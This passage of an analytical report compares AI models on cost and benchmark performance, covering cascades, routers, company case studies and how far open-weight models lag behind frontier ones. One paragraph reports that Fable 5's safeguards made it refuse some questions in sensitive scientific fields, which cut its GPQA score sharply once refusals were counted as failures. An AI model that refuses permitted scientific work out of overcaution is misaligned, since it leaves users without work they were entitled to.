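| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% |

Kimi K3, which had matched Fable 5 on web programming, did not pass once. A strict pass mark exaggerates such gaps, because an attempt that meets 90% of the criteria counts the same as one that meets none. Even so, a firm that trusted Kimi with its tax returns because it had done well on the firm's website would have been badly misled. Even a frontier model would have failed about nine times in ten.

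The highest score went to Sonnet 5.5 rather than to Fable, Anthropic's top model. Sonnet also beat GPT-6 Astra on a broader index of finance, software and other work tasks. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists October scores of 68.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, 67.0% for Sonnet 5.5, 63.1% for Astra and 55.2% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. Buyers should therefore compare the best few models on work like their own before assuming the most expensive is the most capable.

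Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* reports costs across the firm's own set of tests. GLM-5.2 cost 96 cents per task at maximum effort, and Fable 5.1 cost $2.37 at low effort, its cheapest setting. Fable's best score was 53, at maximum effort, and GLM's best was 34. The extra 19 points therefore cost more than the $1.41 difference between those two prices, since $2.37 is Fable's price at low effort.

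Some benchmarks deliberately focus on work where better models matter most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. They left out government and real estate to track progress where frontier models would have the greatest effect. "Many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2," they write. This selection is sensible for measuring the frontier, but the gaps between models will probably be larger on these tasks than in ordinary office work.

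### What the scores leave out

A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy can mean a large cut in errors. The analyst firm Signal65 tested models on workflows from five job roles and found that Fable 5.1 succeeded on 93%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 86%. Fable 5.1 therefore failed 7 times in 100 rather than 14, which would halve the work for the people who deal with the failures.

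Signal65 also calculated how many correctly completed tasks $100 would buy: 41 from Fable 5.1, 74 from Opus 5, 191 from GLM-5.2 on rented hardware and 1,295 from Qwen3.8-27B. These figures leave out the cost of errors. At Fable's error rate, 10,000 jobs would produce about 140 failures. Signal65 reports 1.73 times as many weighted errors for Opus as for Fable, so if that ratio applies to these jobs, Opus would produce about 240 failures. Fable would cost about $11,000 more and prevent about 100 failures, so it would be worth choosing if the average failure did more than about $110 of damage. A mistake that takes ten minutes to fix would not justify the premium, but a mistaken payment to a supplier might.

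Most benchmarks also test common cases, which can hide weaknesses in less common ones. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 word, negotiation and navigation games in 30 languages. Both commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, outscored all seven open-weight models in each of the 24 official languages of the European Union. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model overall, scored 65.6 in English and 40.5 in Irish, while GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 and 84.9. An Irish public body that relied on the English results would have underestimated how much worse GLM-5.2 performs than GPT-5.4 in Irish.

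The same study found that work in languages other than English usually costs more. Models split Finnish, Maltese and Estonian words into about twice as many tokens as English ones. For Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run as for English and achieved 58% of its English score. The researchers ran the tests only once in each language, so small differences between models or languages could be due to chance. The gap between the commercial and open-weight models was larger, averaging at least 16 points.

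Frontier models also have gaps. Anthropic's safeguards led Fable 5 to refuse some questions in sensitive fields, and an optional setting passed those questions to Opus 4.8. With that setting on, the system scored 93% on the science test GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's trials. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 56% when refusals were counted as failures. Fable's overall score on Vals AI's index fell by only about 0.2 points, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have missed a serious problem for scientific work.

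Accuracy scores also don't measure how long a task takes, and tokens per second is a poor guide to it. Artificial Analysis recorded 141 tokens per second from GLM-5.2 without reasoning and 67 from Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, but a faster model may finish later if it writes twice as much or has to start again. On the Rails tasks, Fable 5.1's median run took 5.4 minutes and Opus 5's took 9.7, though they succeeded equally often. Many tests are also much shorter than real projects, and the 37-cent cost gap in the Harbor trials suggests that those jobs were fairly brief.

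Hosted models can also become unavailable. *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* recounts that in early September, services from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all had problems within a few hours of one another. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept working, but it would have had to buy those machines and deal with its own breakdowns.

Privacy rules can exclude frontier models. Many hospitals cannot send patient records to an outside company, so a model running on the hospital's own computers may be the only kind its staff can use, as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out. The choice of small model then matters a great deal. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, scored 67.5%. That gap was wider than the gap between any of the smaller models and the larger model in the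 same family.

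## Using cheap and frontier models together

Unless privacy rules prevent it, a buyer can use a cheap model and a frontier model in the same product and divide the work between them in several ways.

A *router* is software that picks a model for each request before any model answers it. A typical router compares the request with past ones, estimates how likely each model is to answer correctly, and weighs that chance against the model's price. The customer then pays for a single answer.

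In a *cascade*, the cheap model answers every request first. The software then scores the model's confidence in its answer, either from the probabilities it assigned to the words it chose or by asking it whether the answer is correct. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the frontier model answers the same request, and the customer pays for both attempts.

A *planner-and-worker* system suits large jobs. A frontier model breaks the job into pieces and writes instructions for each one, and cheap models carry them out. Some companies instead have a cheap model run the whole job and call a frontier model for advice when it gets stuck.

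### When a cascade saves money

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula for a cascade's error rate:

cascade error = (1 − p) × e₁ + p × e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁)

Here p is the share of requests that the cascade defers (passes to the larger model), and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the cheap and large models across all requests. D is the set of deferred requests, and E₁ and E₂ are the sets of requests that the cheap and large models would get wrong. Cov, the covariance of two sets, is the share of requests in both, minus the share that would be in both by chance.

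Without the covariances, the formula gives the error rate of a cascade that defers at random. The last term lowers the error rate when the cascade defers the requests that the cheap model gets wrong. The term before it usually raises the error rate, since those requests are often hard for the large model too. The saving therefore depends on whether the cheap model can detect its own errors.

Take the two models from the break-even example, one that costs 2 cents a task and errs on 8% of tasks, and one that costs 30 cents and errs on 3%. A cascade that defers 20 tasks in every 100 costs

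$0.02 + 0.20 × $0.30 = $0.08 per task

Suppose the 20 deferred tasks include six of the cheap model's eight mistakes, so the other two reach the user. The frontier model gets two of the 20 wrong, an error rate of 10% instead of its usual 3%, because these tasks are harder than average. The total is four errors per 100 tasks. In the formula, random deferral gives an error rate of 7%, shared difficulty adds 1.4 percentage points, and deferring the right tasks subtracts 4.4.

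| | Cost per task | Errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | $0.02 | 8 |
| Cascade that defers at random | $0.08 | 7 |
| Cascade that catches three quarters of the errors | $0.08 | 4 |
| Frontier model alone | $0.30 | 3 |

The good cascade costs 6 cents more per task than the cheap model and avoids four errors per 100 tasks, so it is the better buy if an error costs more than $1.50. Using the frontier model for every task costs another 22 cents per task and avoids one more error per 100, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $22. The random cascade is never the best choice, whatever an error costs.

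A buyer limited to one model would switch from the cheap one to the frontier one at $5.60. Between $5.60 and $22, the cascade therefore reduces use of the frontier model. Between $1.50 and $5.60 it increases that use, because buyers who would otherwise have used only the cheap model send a fifth of their tasks to the frontier one.

In their own trials, Zellinger and Thomson found a much lower limit. They tested three cascades on questions from their MATH experiment, and the large model alone usually did better once an error cost more than 10 cents. Their large model was the inexpensive Qwen3-235B, so a cascade could save little money. When they also valued waiting time at $30 an hour, the limit rose to $10, because a cascade answers quickly when it does not defer to the large model.

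The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. On its own, the model did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it made the best first stage, and its cascade beat Qwen alone even when each error cost $10,000. It was better than the other two models at judging its own answers. A buyer choosing a first stage should therefore test both how often a model makes errors and how well it detects them.

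But the evidence for this exception is thin. The same Llama model graded all the answers, which may have made its self-assessments look better than they were. The test also had only 250 questions. At $10,000 an error, one extra mistake would add $40 to the average cost of a question, so the result shows only that this cascade made no more mistakes than Qwen on those questions.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found cascades more useful than Zellinger and Thomson did. On five benchmarks, the best two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Bouchard looks for the best way to spend a fixed budget, while Zellinger and Thomson let buyers spend more when mistakes are costly enough. A fixed budget favours cascades because a buyer limited to one model may have to leave part of the money unspent.

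Allowing a cascade to use more than two models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of Bouchard's 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. When a model has low confidence in its answer, the question is often hard for every model, so the later ones get it wrong too.

Measuring the small model's confidence can cost as much as the cascade saves. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a method that asks the small model each question ten times and measures how much the answers disagree. On school maths problems, it gave up to nine points more accuracy than passing the same number of questions to the larger model at random. But the buyer pays for ten answers to every question, including the easy ones. In the worked example, those answers would cost 20 cents instead of 2, raising the cost of the good cascade from 8 cents to 26.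 The cascade would then beat the cheap model only if an error cost more than $6, and the frontier model only if an error cost less than $4, so it would never be the best choice.

Some signals need less computation than drawing ten samples. Bouchard's confidence scores came from the same run that produced the answer. Pishehvar and colleagues found that, on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, a rule based on the number of digits and operations in the question worked as well as the ten samples. No signal helps when both models are bound to fail, as was mostly the case on Pishehvar and colleagues' questions about obscure facts.

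### Why routers disappoint

A router has less information than a cascade, because it chooses a model before any model has answered. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On one benchmark, the 15 best methods were within 0.23 points of one another. A simple method that looks up similar past questions and checks which models got them right was among the top two on every benchmark.

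The best routers were still 10 to 30 points less accurate than a perfect one, which would always choose a model with the right answer if there was one. Ten times as much training data, together with other improvements, added only 1.24 points on average. The routers had mostly learned which models are best overall, and could predict little from a question's wording about which model would get it wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see the beginning of each model's answer, which would make them more like cascades.

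No real router could match a perfect one, which has the benefit of hindsight. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) used a much easier standard. It compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, with the odds adjusted so that the random choice cost the same as the router. On 800 questions covering eight kinds of task, no router beat the random choice, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate. Access to newer models does not explain the gap, because no router beat a random choice between two models from its own list either.

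Wang and colleagues found that the routers took little account of how hard a question was. In five settings, they tended to use more expensive models for questions with shorter answers, although questions with longer answers are usually harder. Many routers sent nearly every question from one source to the same model, so an easy maths question could go to an expensive model because similar-looking ones were hard. Most routers also chose among too many models, including some that cost more than a better alternative.

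Wang and colleagues built a router that avoided all these faults, but it was no more accurate than choosing between models at random for the same cost. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less, so there was little to gain from knowing which questions to send to Opus. Each error avoided by using Opus instead of Gemini for every question would have cost about as much as 60 Opus answers. The test covered only single questions in English, and routers may help more on long jobs, where the gap between models is often wider.

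*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reported somewhat better results. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but several other routers could not match it at any setting, and the commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate. These savings may not carry over to a buyer whose requests differ from the router's training data. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that no router was more accurate than the best single model on unfamiliar kinds of question, even ignoring cost.

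Routers can also use cheap models too little or too much. *RouterArena* (2025), a comparison of 12 routers, concluded that they used them too little. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for about 79% of general requests, but the router learned to pick it almost every time. On medical questions, it got 39% right, although about 83% could be answered by at least one of the available models.

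Switching models partway through a conversation also adds cost, because the new model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. At peak hours, uncached input costs more per token with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than cached input does with GPT-6 Astra, so moving a long conversation from Astra to DeepSeek raises the input cost of the next turn. The switch saves money only if lower costs for output and later turns outweigh that increase.

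### Cursor, Harvey and Coinbase

Companies report larger savings than the router studies do, but some of them sell the products involved. Cursor sells a coding tool and its own cheap model, Composer. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how Cursor had teams of AI agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the tests that Cursor used to grade them. The web browser that some coverage, including 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), attributes to these agents was an earlier Cursor project.

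The costs below come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor only informally graded the runs that used Opus alone or Fable alone. The other four runs eventually passed every test.

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
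| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The gap between $10,565 and $1,339 overstates the benefit of mixing, because those two runs also used different frontier models. With Opus as the planner in both cases, replacing the Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by 74%. Grok 4.5 did the whole job alone for $1,928, so a buyer could have had most of the saving without mixing models. Token use also contributed to the gap, since the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. The difference in average price per token was much smaller.

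Lin argues that a large job needs a frontier model at only a few moments, such as breaking up the work and making the main design decisions, and that cheaper models can then follow the instructions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show it, because Cursor did not report a run with Composer as its own planner. A more expensive planner was also not clearly better. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's because it used fewer tokens, but its workers then used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers.

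Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, uses a cheap model by default, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 handles everyday tasks and calls Fable 5 when it classifies a task as too hard. In June, Harvey and Fireworks, a company that sells hosting and training for open-weight models, tested a similar arrangement on 100 legal tasks with an earlier pair of models. A task passed only if the work met every criterion.

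| | Tasks passed, of 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1, with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |

GLM called the adviser less than once per task on average. The saving over Opus is large, but on 100 tasks the differences in passes could easily be due to chance. If the adviser did add six passes, each extra pass cost about $41, which is little compared with a lawyer's time. Like a cascade, this approach depends on the cheap model detecting when it needs help.

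When Artificial Analysis independently ran Harvey's benchmark, Fable 5 fully passed 14.2% of the tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each passed 7.5%. That gap may explain why Harvey still wants access to a frontier model, though the company is also trying to reduce its need for such models. Fireworks trained the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on successful attempts at similar tasks, and the trained model passed 15 of the 100 tasks for $84 with no adviser. Harvey has since developed its own legal model, Tenet, from Kimi K3.

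Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had halved its AI spending while using more tokens than ever, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. Coinbase uses a router that chooses models based on the task, the price and how much text the provider may already have cached. But the company was also trying out cheap open-weight models as the default for its engineers, and it raised its cache hit rate from 5% to 60%. If that rate refers to input tokens, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, better caching alone would cut the average price of input by about half. The router could therefore have contributed little to the savings.

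### How mixing affects the frontier labs

Mixing cheap and frontier models greatly reduces what a customer pays for the frontier models, but these can still account for most of the bill. The table compares the worked cascade example with the Cursor and Harvey tests. The Harvey figure is an upper limit because GLM also did more work when it had an adviser.

| | Frontier model alone | Mixed system, total | Mixed system, frontier part |
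|---|---|---|---|
| Worked cascade, per task | $0.30 | $0.08 | $0.06 |
| Cursor, Opus with Composer | $5,153 | $1,339 | $928 |
| Harvey, Opus with GLM | $954 | $368 | up to $247 |

If all of a lab's customers moved from its frontier model to a mixed system like these, the lab would need to sell roughly four to six times as much work to keep the same revenue. Some of the extra work could come from buyers who would not have paid for a frontier model on every task.

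BeInCrypto's *What Will Be AI's Biggest Bottleneck?* reports that Armstrong expects the shift to go further, with 80% of AI workloads moving within 18 months to models that are 99% cheaper. If all workloads cost the same today, that would cut total spending by 79%, and the 20% of workloads left on frontier models would make up 96% of the remaining spending.

Cheap and frontier models are partly complements in a mixed system, although the original claim treats them as substitutes. Under a strict value test, buyers would use far fewer frontier tokens per task, but many would still depend on a frontier model for the hardest part. That dependence gives the labs only limited power to raise prices. If Anthropic had doubled the price of Opus, Cursor's cheapest run would have cost $2,267, and Grok alone would have been the better buy.

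## How long a cheaper model stays good enough

A cheaper model that is good enough today may not be the right choice in six months, because what cheap models can do, what frontier models can do and what buyers want all change quickly. Suppose a frontier model becomes the first to handle some task in January, and cheap models are four months behind. From May, a cheap model can do the task too, and if the task never changes, nobody needs to pay frontier prices for it again. But a buyer who always wants the hardest work AI can do will never find a cheap model good enough. Most buyers fall somewhere in between, so the case for cheaper models depends on how long the lag is and how fast buyers' demands rise.

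### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to reach its score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 4 November. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and scored 323, which put it 175 days behind.

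The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo 177, although neither model had changed. Frontier scores also rise in jumps, so a difference of a point or two can change the measured lag by weeks. Raschka points out that the labs may have had private models that reached these scores earlier.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and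 DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models during most of 2025.

The estimated lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, even by accident, so their models may look better on it than they are. A buyer's own work is more like a private test, so the longer estimate is probably the safer guide.

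A steady trend in the gap is hard to see. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, shows the gap falling from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

A model that is months behind can still do everything a particular buyer needs. Bochinski (2026) writes in *The Kimi K3 Moment* that he used Kimi K3 alongside Claude for ordinary programming and could not tell them apart. This is one developer's impression, but it makes sense if both models could do his work. A model that is behind can also still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of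 six versions.

### Why the same performance gets cheaper

While cheap models catch up, the price of any given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used past and current costs of running benchmarks to track this fall. The price of matching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, it halves every four or five months. An earlier analysis from Epoch AI found that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The fastest falls were recent, so they may not last.

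Some of the fall comes from better chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that newer chips can speed up inference much more than they speed up raw arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic.

Better methods account for a large share of the rest. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where competition between hosts limits changes in profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year.

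Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on more data. They pay for the extra training once, and the smaller model then saves money on every answer. For a fixed training budget, a particular ratio of training data to parameters gives the most capable model. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models use about 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 estimate of that ratio.

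Competition lowers prices even when costs stay the same. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the price, according to Epoch AI. Part of that difference was probably OpenAI's profit margin.

Falling prices can also make an old cheap model a bad buy, even if its performance hasn't changed. In the earlier example, a 2-cent model errs on 8% of tasks and a 30-cent frontier model errs on 3%. After a year of five- to tenfold price falls, the frontier model's old performance would cost 3 to 6 cents. An error would then have to cost a buyer only 20 to 80 cents, rather than $5.60, to justify paying for the lower error rate. Many buyers who had accepted an 8% error rate would now pay the few extra cents.

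### Cheaper models from the frontier labs

Much of the pressure on frontier models comes from the labs that make them. In July, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its top model. It released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. By 23 October, it was also selling Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, or 40% of the July price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Artificial Analysis scores from that day of 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Fable 5.1. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the same order on Epoch AI's index, where Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 166 points.

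Anthropic's most expensive model had therefore lost its lead to a cheaper Anthropic model in less than eight weeks. The saving per task may have been smaller than the saving per token.

Anthropic had good reason to let Opus 5.5 compete with its own Fable. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October at $2 and $10, half the price of Opus 5.5, and scored 55. A customer who no longer wanted to pay for Fable could easily have switched to Kimi, and selling that customer Opus at least kept the account. Moonshot faced similar pressure, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi.

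The top tier then moved ahead again. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November. That is eight points above Fable 5.1, a gain as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models. In October, Kimi was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

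### How fast buyers' demands rise

A better frontier model matters to buyers if it can do paid work that no model could do before. The best-known measure of this is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

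The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This gives a rough idea of what a lag means in practice:

cheap model's horizon = frontier horizon ÷ 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

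If the frontier horizon is 27 hours, a model three months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and one six months behind about 8.5 hours. This assumes that models lag by as much on METR's tasks as they do on general indexes, which may not be true. By the same formula, when the frontier horizon was one hour in March 2025, a model three months behind would have had a horizon of 34 minutes. The ratio is the same, but 12 hours of skilled work is worth much more to a buyer than 26 minutes.

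Many jobs don't get longer in this sense when the amount of work grows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, sorting a million documents is a very short task done a million times. Once a cheap model sorts documents accurately enough, a firm with ten times as many documents needs more tokens but not a better model. The same is true of summaries, provided the kind of document and the required standard stay the same.

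Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, while frontier models keep their customers for other work. An earlier Interconnects review of the market described costs falling dramatically once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks".

It is unclear how soon models will be able to do those valuable tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its researchers found that agents do worse on messier work. Its November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

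Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. One extrapolation put the length of tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam's comparison relies on a general capability index to estimate these time horizons, and it includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its own use.

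If Naam is right, the range of paid work that frontier models can do is growing more slowly than METR's headline figure suggests. Even so, cheap models may not be good enough for ordinary jobs. If even the best models fail a fifth of the time on tasks of about ten minutes, a better model could easily be worth paying more for.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee. A buyer with similar work may have no reason to pay for any model until one meets that standard, and the first to do so will probably be a frontier model.

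The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that the same proportional increase in horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The lag formula is therefore a poor guide for models with short horizons.

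### Will cheap models converge on the best?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) predict that they will. Their paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argues that the returns to extra computing power shrink so quickly that even a lab whose budget grows much faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage. The argument starts from a regularity in how language models learn. A model's *excess error*, meaning how far its predictions of the next token fall short of the best possible, follows a curve of roughly this form:

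excess error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and k and a are constants. Published estimates of a are around 0.15, so ten times as much computing power cuts excess error by only about 30%.

The table illustrates this with made-up computing budgets. The leader starts with 100 times the follower's budget, and whenever the follower's budget grows tenfold, the leader's grows a hundredfold. The follower's starting error is set to 1.

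| Follower's computing power | Leader's computing power | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 8 |

The difference in error more than halves, even though the leader ends up with a million times as much computing power as the follower. The leader's advantage shrinks for short questions, where a buyer cares how many more answers the better model gets right.

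The opposite forecast relies on the ratio of the two models' excess errors. Sinha and colleagues used a formula for long tasks in which the number of steps a model can complete half the time is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If that error rate were proportional to excess error, the leader in the table could finish jobs twice as long as the follower could at first, and eight times as long by the end. Buyers with long jobs would then value the leader's small accuracy advantage more and more, even as it shrank.

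Both forecasts could therefore be right about different kinds of work, but each has a weak point. Gundlach and his co-authors assume that the goal of training stays fixed, as it does when a model only learns to predict text. But labs now also train models by having them practise long tasks, and can keep choosing new ones. The forecast of growing gaps assumes that errors per step follow prediction error, which is far from certain, and that agents don't recover from their mistakes, though they often do.

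A steady lag in months does not decide between them. In the table, the follower needs two tenfold increases in computing power to match the leader's starting error. It needs six to match the leader's error in the second row, and by then the leader is four increases past that point. The lag doubles while the difference in error shrinks. Real followers have done better, staying within a few months of the frontier for much of the past two years.

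The evidence so far is consistent with cheaper models catching up with frontier models on fixed tasks. Cheap models now do well on many tests that only frontier models could pass a year or two earlier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier performance within a year.

There is little sign of convergence in overall capability. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Frontier progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with no sign of strong diminishing returns. If progress has doubled in speed, the same lag in months now means twice the gap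 in capability. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What cheap models learn from frontier models

Followers keep up on smaller budgets partly because they can learn from the leaders. In *distillation*, a developer has a strong model, the teacher, answer many questions, then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same answers. A rival that pays for access to the teacher usually gets only the text of its answers, while a lab distilling its own model can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information.

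In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. A copy trained by trial and error for more than 10,000 steps solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, while a copy trained on answers that the much larger R1 had helped to produce solved 72.6%. Learning from the stronger model was also cheaper. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger starting models and more large-scale trial-and-error training.

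Distillation transfers only abilities the teacher model already has, so it helps followers catch up more than it helps them lead. A lab can also use its own frontier model to train its cheaper models, so some of what it spends on training the frontier model also benefits the cheaper ones.

Followers copy methods as well as answers. Published papers describe many of these methods, staff take others to new employers, and rivals can learn where to look just from knowing that an approach has worked. The labs evidently consider this information valuable, since Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

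It is hard to tell how much of a cheap model's ability comes from a particular frontier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1 and outscored it on one index. That left Moonshot little time to learn from Fable 5.1, so most of Kimi's ability must have come from earlier models or Moonshot's own work.

Interconnects suggests that closed labs could dominate in one area by training directly on feedback from their users. This advantage is harder to copy because a rival can buy a model's answers but cannot see how millions of customers reacted to them. If this kind of training becomes more important, cheaper models could take longer to catch up on the work those customers do most.

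If frontier labs released new models less often, cheap models would probably close some of the gap at first, since their developers are still learning from models already on sale. After that, these developers would have less to copy. Better chips and more efficient training would continue to lower the price of existing abilities, but the developers would have to discover more of the new abilities themselves.

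## What customers did when AI bills came under scrutiny in 2026

Early in 2026, many companies treated heavy AI use as good in itself. By the summer, their finance departments were applying the buyer's test by asking what the money had bought. Their response offers partial evidence on whether this test favours cheaper models. The evidence is partial because customers compared AI's worth with list prices, which for some labs do not cover full costs.

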